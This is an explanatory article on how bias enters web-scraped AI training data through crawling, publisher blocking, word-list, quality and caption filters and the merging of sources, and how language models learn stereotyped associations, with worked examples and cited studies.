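# Bias in web-scraped training data, and why it often shows only when a model is used

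## What is web-scraped training data, and what counts as bias in it?

Web-scraped training data is text and images that software has copied from public web pages and that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on it, as are image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. People made this material for other purposes, and it reflects their habits, including whom they write about, in which roles, and with which adjectives. A model trained on the material can pick up those habits. Researchers call the result bias, but they use the word for several things, so two people who disagree about whether a system is biased may be measuring different ones.

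### From a web page to a product

Web-scraped training data comes from web crawls, which are automated collections of web pages. The largest free crawl comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl chooses pages partly by links, favouring sites that many other sites link to. The archive is therefore neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and communities with little presence online are less likely to be included, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-Mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) reports that in one crawl from late 2023, about 44% of the content was in English and about 5% in German, the next most common language. In C4, a widely used English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, 51.3% of the pages were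 hosted in the United States and 3.4% in India.

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech and much else in its archive because some researchers want to study such material. Developers therefore run the pages through filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which pages stay. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 language models, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language (only English stayed) left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion, or roughly one in eighty of the original documents, contributed text to the final training set.

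If the firm's page is kept after these steps, developers combine it with material from other sources. The data mixture is the set of sources they use for training and the share they give to each. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1% of the Olmo 3 mixture, scientific PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. The rest was mathematics pages, research papers and encyclopedias. The Olmo 3 team set the proportions by training many small models on different blends and choosing the blend with the best predicted scores on a set of capability tests. That blend gave science and software pages far more weight than they have on the web. This also changed whose writing the model was trained on most, although the team didn't choose the blend for that reason.

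Merging datasets with different names can add the same text more than once. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which presents a language model small enough to run on a phone, combined three well-known collections that all derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates across its whole pool cut the text by 11.6%, mostly because the Common Crawl derivatives overlapped.

Training then has two main parts. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of its training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by shorter runs on text the team had selected to strengthen particular skills. Post-training uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good answers to make the model follow instructions and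 behave as its developer wants. The Olmo team made two versions from one pre-trained model, one that reasons at length and one that replies directly, so models trained on the same web data can behave quite differently. A company that builds a product on either version adds its own instructions, feeds in data such as résumés or patient notes, and decides what happens to the output.

Image generators can start from the same crawl. They learn from images paired with captions, so the firm's staff photograph would enter only with the text attached to it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) describes how early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, learned from the 2.3 billion English pairs in a public dataset called LAION-5B. LAION, the group that assembled the dataset, used Common Crawl to find its material, according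 to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025). Web associations can also enter through the text encoder, the component that turns the user's request into numbers, because developers usually take one that has already learned from web data. If the encoder places "doctor" close to male terms, the picture is skewed towards men before any drawing begins, as Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. A photograph of an engineer's face also generally shows the engineer's sex and skin colour, which a sentence can leave open.

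Search engines also crawl the web, but they have traditionally ranked pages that other people wrote, so bias in their results lies in which pages they select and how they order them. That difference has narrowed now that Google places summaries above many of its results. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google's Gemini models write these summaries from indexed pages. Since August 2026, the summaries have opened fully expanded for some searches.

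### What "bias" can mean

Sometimes people call data biased because a group appears in it too rarely. For example, India's share of C4 is small given how many people there speak English. An image generator has the same problem in its output if it almost never draws a woman when someone asks for an engineer.

Data can also be biased in how it portrays a group that appears often. For example, a dataset with as many women as men may show the women mostly in kitchens. Smith and colleagues cite an image generator that produced dark-skinned faces for the prompt "a person stealing", although the prompt did not mention race. This kind of bias is an association between a group and a trait, so counting the people in each group would not reveal it. In training data, these associations take the form of co-occurrence, which is how often two words, or a word and a kind of person in an image, appear together.

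Another form of bias is unequal treatment in a decision, such as when a system ranks one applicant above another because of the name on the résumé. Associations may cause unequal treatment, but they don't always. A model that links engineering with men could give equal scores to two résumés that differ only in the name if their contents make the decision clear, but unequal scores if the decision is close.

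Research has often failed to distinguish these meanings. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found "racial bias" used for quite separate behaviours. In one case, software placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In another, software rated posts written in African-American English as more offensive than other posts. The first problem concerns how text portrays a group, while the second concerns how software treats people from that group when they write.

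Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by the kind of harm they addressed. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some measured stereotypes because these might do damage in résumé filtering, but did not measure that damage. This is partly a matter of convenience. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on how to design tests for such harms, observes that tests further from real outcomes are easier to build, and that one might expect the differences they find to lead to harm later.

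Depiction is no less important despite that gap in the early literature. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, even without proof that it led to something like a lost job. Smith and colleagues offer some support for this view, citing user studies in which skewed images changed what people believed about the make-up of real groups.

### Biased compared with what?

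Smith and colleagues use "bias" only for a measured gap and "fairness" only for the standard a system ought to meet. Blodgett and colleagues think that analysing bias already involves judging which behaviour is harmful. On either view, somebody has to choose a baseline from which to measure the gap. For pictures of people at work, possible baselines include equal shares, labour statistics and the training data.

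Seshadri and colleagues give engineers as their leading example. When they asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of engineers, about 10% showed women. Among training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, the share was 25%. They calculated amplification, the degree to which a model exaggerates its data, as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers this gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. But many captions state the person's gender, and people tend to state it when it is unexpected. Captions named the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training images and only 30% of the male ones. A request for "an engineer" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and among those the share of women was 10%. Measured against them, amplification for engineers falls to zero. Across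 62 occupations the average fell from 12.6 points to 8.7 after the same correction, and to 4.4 when the researchers also picked captions worded like their requests.

Labour statistics also give different baselines depending on which jobs count as engineering. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women held 19.3% of US architecture and engineering jobs in 2025, a category that includes architects and technicians. Women were 11.2% of mechanical engineers and 24.9% of chemical engineers. The table below compares these baselines with the 10% that Seshadri and colleagues found and with a hypothetical generator in whose output 22% of engineers are women.

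| Baseline | Women | Generator at 10% | Imaginary generator at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few | 28 points too few |
| US architecture and engineering workers, 2025 | 19.3% | 9.3 points too few | 2.7 points too many |
| US mechanical engineers, 2025 | 11.2% | 1.2 points too few | 10.8 points too many |
| Training images, any "engineer" caption | 25% | 15 points too few | 3 points too few |
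| Training images, caption names no gender | 10% | no gap | 12 points too many |

The same pictures from the imaginary generator show too few women compared with equal shares, slightly too many compared with the workforce, and either too few or too many compared with the generator's own training data.

Real results can reverse in the same way. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial image generators and concluded that they amplify job stereotypes relative to labour data. In stereotypically male jobs, they drew men 93.0% of the time, against 81.1% in the US workforce, which fits the conclusion. In stereotypically female jobs, they drew men 22.5% of the time. This is far below an equal share but above the 17.0% in the workforce, so the generators softened the stereotype. In jobs with no strong stereotype, they drew men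 68.3% of the time, against 49.8% in the workforce. A simpler reading is that the generators overrepresented men in all three groups, relative to the workforce. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing software and used language models to look up the labour figures, so small differences deserve some caution.

Other findings hold for almost any baseline. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that 96 to 97% of the engineers were men, a smaller share of women than in any row of the table. (The share of women is lower than the 10% above partly because they used other prompts and other software to classify faces.) Their results also show how ambiguous a job title can be. Women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeepers, and a request for "a cleaner" could mean either.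 The models drew women 8 to 20% of the time, which is too few on both readings. The definition matters more for "scientist". Women are 48% of scientists overall and about 20% of physicists, so the best of the four models, at 18%, is either badly skewed or nearly right, depending on which is meant.

Even with a baseline, researchers still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that in most studies of image generators, researchers measure the distance from an ideal but never state what distance would be acceptable.

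### Is an accurate picture biased?

Suppose an image generator's pictures of engineers matched the workforce exactly, with 19 women in every 100. One can argue that the generator is unbiased, because in statistics bias means a systematic departure from the true value. Showing equal numbers of women and men would misinform anyone who took the pictures as evidence about the profession, and could hide an imbalance that campaigners want people to notice.

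The argument against matching workforce statistics is that they may reflect discrimination. If schools and employers kept women out of engineering, images that reproduce the resulting proportion make the effect of exclusion look like a fact about women. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that merely preserving the bias of the training data may be undesirable. Most users also ask for only one picture, so they never see the proportion that a hundred would show. It is also unclear which country's workforce a product used in many countries should match.

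Much of this dispute goes away once the use is clear. A model asked for the share of women in engineering should give the true number, but a model that shortlists engineers should not use that number, because it is not evidence of whether a woman who has applied can do the work. An accurate generalisation becomes a stereotype when someone applies it to an individual without evidence about that individual. Pictures of imaginary people are a harder case, because there is no applicant to wrong and often no factual question to answer. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about what the right proportion is.

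### Tests and outcomes

Because so much depends on how a model is used, it matters whether someone measures bias with a bias test or in an application outcome. A bias test is a standard set of questions or measurements that scores a model apart from any particular use. Examples include the 75 prompts that Contreras gave to every generator and a measure of how close certain names lie to unpleasant words. An application outcome is what a finished system does in a given use, such as which applicants it shortlists or whom it depicts in a company's brochure.

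A paired audit can examine outcomes by changing only the group signal in a request and comparing the two results. For example, an auditor might submit the same résumé twice, once under a typically male name and once under a typically female one. This avoids disagreement over which baseline to use, because the two versions are compared with each other. The method works less well when a request has no group signal to change, such as one that simply asks for a picture of an engineer.

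Developers can test a model for bias before release, when it is not yet ranking real applicants or describing real patients. Employers, hospitals and readers see the results of its use later, in settings the tests may never have included. A model can therefore pass its tests and still treat people differently in use.

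## How do stereotypes get into a dataset built from the web?

Most of the stereotypes in a web dataset come from the web itself, where people wrote them into news stories, product pages, forum posts and photo captions. Before training, a crawler selects some pages, filters discard most of those, and developers merge the rest with other sources. Each step changes how often a group appears and what the surrounding text says about it, usually unintentionally. Merging can also create an association that none of the original sources contained.

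### Which pages the crawler collects

Common Crawl cannot collect everything it knows about. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion web addresses, while a single crawl took about three billion. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose. Since 2017 they have relied mostly on a measure called harmonic centrality, which scores each domain (a website such as bbc.co.uk) by how easily one can reach it from other domains by following links. In its standard form, the score of a domain x is

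H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing. Domains with high scores are more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler takes more of their pages. It also gives priority to pages that are new or that it has not visited recently. Even so, about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

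Links reflect what people who build websites pay attention to. A community gets few links if it has few sites of its own, or if its members mostly talk on platforms such as Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl. Other people's pages about that community may still score highly. A dataset can therefore contain plenty of text about a community but little written by its members.

The crawler is also biased towards English, because Common Crawl runs its equipment in the United States and sites with several languages tend to send it their English version. But this is probably not the main reason the archive contains so much English. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a sample of a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites, about half of which are mainly in English. The crawl had less adult content and more German,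 but otherwise its languages and subjects were close to those of the popular sites. Small communities' sites rarely make the top million, so the comparison is weak evidence about them.

Common Crawl leaves hate speech in its archive for researchers to study. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, estimated how much there is. They ran three hate-speech detectors on a 1% sample of a crawl from late 2020, about 5.8 million pages. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. The totals are similar, but each detector found clear cases that the others missed, so none would work well as a filter on its own.

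### Publishers that block crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl and the large AI companies have generally respected these requests. Before 2023, few sites had reason to name AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler entirely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25% blocked OpenAI's.

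News sites block crawlers much more often than shops do, and some kinds of news site block them far more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 55.4% of the outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, but by only 3.7% of those with low ratings. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

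When some sites block web crawlers, the text that remains will probably become less accurate and more partisan. FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset that the AI company Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl, shows some signs of this. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan sites, whose links circulated mostly among Democrats or mostly among Republicans, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may have published more.

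A shift like this can change how social groups are described in a dataset, because partisan sites describe them in their own terms. Compared with politically balanced text, "immigrant" appeared in the same sentence as "illegal" more often in right-leaning text, and in the same sentence as "detention" more often in left-leaning text. If balanced sites withdraw, these pairings become more common in the training text about immigrants.

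The share of FineWeb that counts as educational has risen slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, even though many educational pages are now blocked. More than 20% of the text that an educational subset of FineWeb drew from crawls before 2024 came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl from those pages. Blocking also affects developers differently. *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, have licensing deals with OpenAI and allow its crawlers but block others, so a public dataset may lack newspapers that OpenAI can still use.

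### What a list of bad words removes

Developers know that the crawl contains abuse and pornography, and an obvious remedy is to delete pages that contain offensive words. The developers of C4, the English dataset described earlier, removed every document that contained even one word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

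In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this word-list filter. The filter reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%). The larger loss of text is to be expected, since longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

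Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", were the most likely to appear in a removed document. The researchers then read a small sample of these documents and found that 22% of those that mentioned lesbians and 36% of those that mentioned gay people were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list mostly caught the kind of page it was meant to catch, but it also removed ordinary writing about people who are often targets of abuse, and it missed hostile pages that avoided the listed words.

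The effect of this filtering on stereotypes about gay people is unclear. Removing pornography should weaken the link between "lesbian" and sex, but removing harmless pages also leaves fewer examples of gay people getting married, going to work or seeing a doctor. Dodge and colleagues did not measure which effect was larger.

The results for dialect are starker. The researchers used a statistical model to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in other varieties. One reason is that the filter matches words regardless of who is speaking. The list includes a racial slur to protect Black readers from abuse, but some Black speakers have reclaimed the word and use it among themselves, where it is less offensive. The filter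 removes documents with either use.

These rates should be treated with caution because nobody knew who had written the documents. The model used to identify varieties of English was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on race. It may have misclassified informal or profane writing as African American English, which would inflate the removal rate. The blocklist was not the main reason the dialect was scarce. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished dataset and, given a removal rate of 42%, must have made up only about 0.11% beforehand.

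The list mattered beyond one dataset because developers reuse each other's work. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Most of the developers used a version someone else had published, and C4 was among the most popular. Developers also face pressure to keep using the same data. According to Baack, the BigScience workshop, a large research collaboration that built an open multilingual model, included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because its results would otherwise have been hard to compare with those of earlier models.

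### Filters that score quality

Other filters try to keep good writing rather than delete bad words. Developers commonly train a classifier to distinguish texts they consider good from random crawled pages. For GPT-3, the 2020 language model on which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT, these reference texts included Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. The developers then run the classifier on the whole crawl and mostly keep pages that it scores as similar to the reference texts, so "quality" here means resemblance to those texts.

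Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers made a useful test because the writers are all students, while their schools differ widely in wealth and location. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

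Topic affected the filter's scores far more. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The scores also had little to do with quality in the usual sense. News from unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored worse than fan fiction. The filter seems to select mainly for subject and genre, so writers from different backgrounds gain or lose depending on what they tend to write about.

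*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, supports this reading. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page on which the owners described themselves, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Removing the 10% of pages that scored lowest on the GPT-3 type of filter cut 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of pages by estate agents. Keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of pages by news correspondents. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its reference put about 20% of pages by women who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in its lowest tenth, twice the average rate. Across occupations, lower prestige was weakly associated with lower scores.

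Lucy and colleagues found that individuals did better than organisations on all the filters, mainly because many company pages are short lists of products. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. This does not contradict the penalty for "I" and "we" in school newspapers, because a personal blog can lose points for its style and still score higher than a catalogue.

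Language filters, which are meant to keep only English pages, had a clearer geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with Eastern Asia as one connected with Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed another English test. Some of the pages mixed English with a local language, and others contained names of people and places that the software misidentified as another language. Asian sites still received the lowest language scores after the researchers adjusted for topic. As a result, a model may learn about life in Asia mostly from English pages written elsewhere.

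Quality filters are also poor at removing hate speech, which can be fluent and well punctuated. Luccioni and Viviano tested a filter that scores pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicts their text. The filter worked well on pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best-scoring third and 1.98% of the worst. For hate speech, one detector flagged 5.8% of the best third and 5.7% of the worst. A second detector showed a modest improvement, flagging 3.5% of the best third and 5.1% of the worst.

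Newer datasets combine simple rules, like those described earlier for Olmo 3, with a different kind of quality score. To build FineWeb's educational subset, Hugging Face had a language model rate half a million passages for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and kept passages that scored at least 3 out of 5. Only about a tenth of FineWeb's text passes, a far larger cut than C4's blocklist made. The filter selects text by one model's ratings of educational value instead of by resemblance to Wikipedia. The studies of dialect and occupation above tested older filters, so they do not show whose writing this one discards, but it probably scores a chemistry lesson higher than a mother's blog.

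### Pairing pictures with captions

Image datasets go through an additional filter because many captions on the web do not describe their pictures. The standard tool is CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a caption belong together. Dataset builders calculate the similarity for each pair and discard pairs below a threshold. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so the associations it learned from them influence which pairs enter the next dataset.

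LAION built LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-caption pairs, and later the much larger LAION-5B, using a filter that checks whether a caption fits its picture. An abusive caption can pass this filter if it fits the picture well. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M.

Some developers hoped that much larger datasets would dilute such material. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Into the LAION's Den* by running a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The share flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, an increase of about 15%. (The researchers' headline figure of 12% is a cautious estimate that allows for sampling error.) Because the dataset had also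 grown more than fivefold, the number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

Birhane and colleagues mention two possible causes besides size. LAION had lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which let in looser matches, and the larger collection may have reached into worse parts of Common Crawl. The detector is also imperfect. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 out of 1 to what looks like a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that bad material becomes rarer as a dataset grows.

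LAION also supplied a score for each image to help users remove explicit pictures. In the larger set, removing every image that scored above the recommended cut-off got rid of many abusive captions, but about 0.24% of the remaining captions were still probably hateful. Some were violent descriptions of women attached to harmless photographs, which a filter that checks only images cannot catch. A hate-speech detector is also little help in finding milder stereotypes. The caption "woman cooking dinner" is not hateful, but a model trained on a million captions like it could still learn to associate cooking with women.

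CLIP filtering also affects which people remain in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public project for comparing ways to filter image data, and kept the best-scoring 30%, as the project does. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with most other identity terms. The C4 blocklist had a similar effect, but unlike the blocklist, CLIP was not designed to detect offensive content.

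The researchers used commercial software to estimate the gender and age of the faces in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one person. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Among people aged 40 to 69, 28% of the men passed the filter, compared with 20 to 24% of the women. Among children and teenagers, girls passed slightly more often than boys. The filter therefore pushed the dataset towards older men and younger women, a pattern familiar from films and advertising.

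The filter also changed which words appeared with each gender. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". The largest differences were between 10 and 20 percentage points. For example, if a crawl had 100 captions linking technology with men and 100 linking it with women, and 45 of the first group passed but only 30 of the second, the filtered dataset would have three captions about men and technology for every two about women and technology.

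The bias does not always favour White people or Western countries. Faces that the researchers' method grouped as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. Western websites generally did better than others, but among countries with enough data, sites in India had the highest pass rate, at 43%, and sites in Japan the lowest, at 10%. Language probably explains much of this, because CLIP learned from English captions. Hong and colleagues also point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, so the differences do not prove that CLIP responds to the people themselves. Among types of website, stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate, about 65%, against 15% for social networks. Stock photographs are staged so that viewers recognise the scene at once, which may be another way for stereotypes to get in, although the study did not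 test this.

### How merging sources can create a new association

After filtering, developers combine sources that differ in the people they describe and the topics they cover. Dodge and colleagues found such differences within C4. Across the whole dataset, words with an emotional tone were positive 73.2% of the time in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" and 65.7% of the time in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from *The New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. Changing the share of each source would therefore change the association in the whole dataset.

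Merging sources can also create an association that none of them contained. For example, a crime-heavy news archive might have 800 captions about men and 200 about women, with half of each group mentioning crime. A lifestyle site might have 200 captions about men and 800 about women, with 5% of each group mentioning crime. Crime is unrelated to gender within each source, but in the merged dataset 41% of captions about men mention crime, compared with 14% of captions about women.

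| | Captions about men | Mention crime | Captions about women | Mention crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Source B | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Merged | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

In the merged dataset, men's captions are about three times as likely as women's to mention crime. This happens because most of the men come from the source that talks about crime. The size of the gap is

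(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.27,

or 27 percentage points. The first bracket is the share of men's captions that come from Source A minus the share of women's captions that do. The second is the difference between the two sources in how often they mention crime. If either bracket is zero, the false association disappears. Statisticians know this effect as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data is absent from, or even opposite to, the pattern in each part.

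An auditor could easily miss the problem. The merged dataset has 1,000 captions about each gender, so it would look balanced in a count of men and women, and separate checks of A and B would not reveal the problem either. The gap also depends on the data mixture, so developers could change it without considering gender. If they used Source B twice, perhaps because it improved their model's writing, 35% of men's captions and 10% of women's would mention crime.

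The best direct evidence that merging datasets can make a model worse comes from medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public collections, treating each collection as a hospital. They compared models trained on one hospital's images with models trained on two hospitals' images, and tested both on patients from the same two hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and scored each model on the group where it was least accurate. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the models were also tested on that hospital's patients.

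The cause was usually a false association between hospital and disease. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of images in one collection and 1.3% in another. X-rays also carry traces of the equipment and procedures that produced them, and a model could tell some of the hospitals apart almost perfectly from an 8-by-8-pixel patch. A model trained on both collections could therefore improve its guesses by recognising the hospital instead of the illness. It would then tend to miss sick patients at the hospital with little pneumonia and raise false alarms at the other. In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy rose for patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest.

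The study used chest X-rays rather than web pages, and its models were much smaller than a chatbot or an image generator, so it does not show how often merged web data creates false links about gender or race. But web sources also differ in subject, style and the people they feature, so the same conditions are often present.

Balancing the sources can help, but it can also reduce a model's performance. Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data. This improved 45 of the 47 cases that merging had made worse, but the result beat a model trained on one hospital alone in only 33 of them. Balancing also reduced performance in 26 of the 61 comparisons where merging had not caused harm, probably because it discarded useful images. To balance a dataset, developers need to know what to balance and which source each item came from. The researchers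 had a hospital and a diagnosis for every X-ray, but web datasets often lack complete records of where their contents came from.

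## How does a model turn patterns in the data into stereotypes?

A language model learns stereotypes much as it learns grammar and facts, by predicting which words go together. If "nurse" usually appears near "she", a model that learns this will predict text about nurses better. It may then apply the pattern to any individual nurse, which makes the pattern a stereotype. Image generators learn similar patterns from pictures and their captions. Experiments support this account, although co-occurrence does not explain all of the bias found in finished models.

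### Why prediction rewards association

Researchers often measure association with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) and P(b) are the shares of sentences that contain each word, and P(a, b) is the share that contains both. A score of zero means the words appear together as often as unrelated words would. Each additional point doubles that frequency.

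For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 sentences, of which 1,000 contain "nurse". "She" appears in 20,000 sentences, or 2% of them all, so by chance it would appear in 20 of the "nurse" sentences, but it appears in 120.

| Pronoun | All sentences | With "nurse", by chance | With "nurse", actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 20,000 | 20 | 120 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 |
| he | 30,000 | 30 | 15 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 |

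A language model never calculates PMI, but training leads it to learn much the same information. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and training penalises it by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the model has read "nurse" in each of these 135 sentences and must now predict which of the two pronouns follows. If it ignored "nurse" and used the pronouns' overall frequencies, it would give "she" a probability of 40%, and its average penalty would be 1.26. Giving the pronouns equal probabilities would reduce the penalty to 1.00. Giving "she" a probability of 89%, its actual share of the 135 sentences, would reduce it to 0.50, the lowest possible value. A model that treats the pronouns equally therefore predicts this dataset less well, so training will move it away from equal treatment.

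Exaggeration also increases the model's penalty, which would rise to 0.75 if it gave "she" a probability of 99%. Pre-training therefore pulls a model towards the proportions in its data and not beyond them. But a program that always picks the most likely word would write "she" for every nurse, turning 89% in the data into 100% in the output. Picking words at random according to their probabilities avoids this.

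Co-occurrence is a crude measure of what a text says. In "The nurse told the patient she could go home", "she" appears near "nurse" but probably refers to the patient. Co-occurrence also doesn't separate prejudice from fact, since most nurses are women.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) give a small example of how a model learns themes from its training text. They trained a model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters, then looked for internal features that responded to eleven themes, such as marriage, class and gender. They found 4 such features in the first of the model's eight layers and 147 in the seventh. They chose themes the novels are known for, so the study provides little evidence about what else the model learned.

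### When the bias appears

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed bias through training in far more detail. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved at different points in training. Most came from two families of open models, Olmo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) and Pythia. They mainly used two bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and an altered version, here with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% should mean no overall preference.

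The smallest Olmo 2 model, with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before training. Its score rose to 54.9% after 10,000 training steps, only 0.5% of pre-training, and to 58.1% after 130,000 steps, or 6.8%. It then changed little, ending at 59.7%. The other models' scores also rose early and then leveled off.

The change in these scores during training is more informative than their distance from 50%. Before training, the model had learned nothing about any group, yet it scored 46% overall and 21% on the pairs about religion. Something else about the sentences, perhaps their length or their rarer words, must affect the result. Pre-training more than doubled the religion score, to 43%, but a score below 50% would usually be read as a preference against stereotypes.

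Bias rose at about the same time as general language ability. Across checkpoints of the small Olmo 2 model, the correlation between the CrowS-Pairs score and success at predicting the last word of a passage was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the checkpoints included. This is weak evidence of a link, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will be highly correlated.

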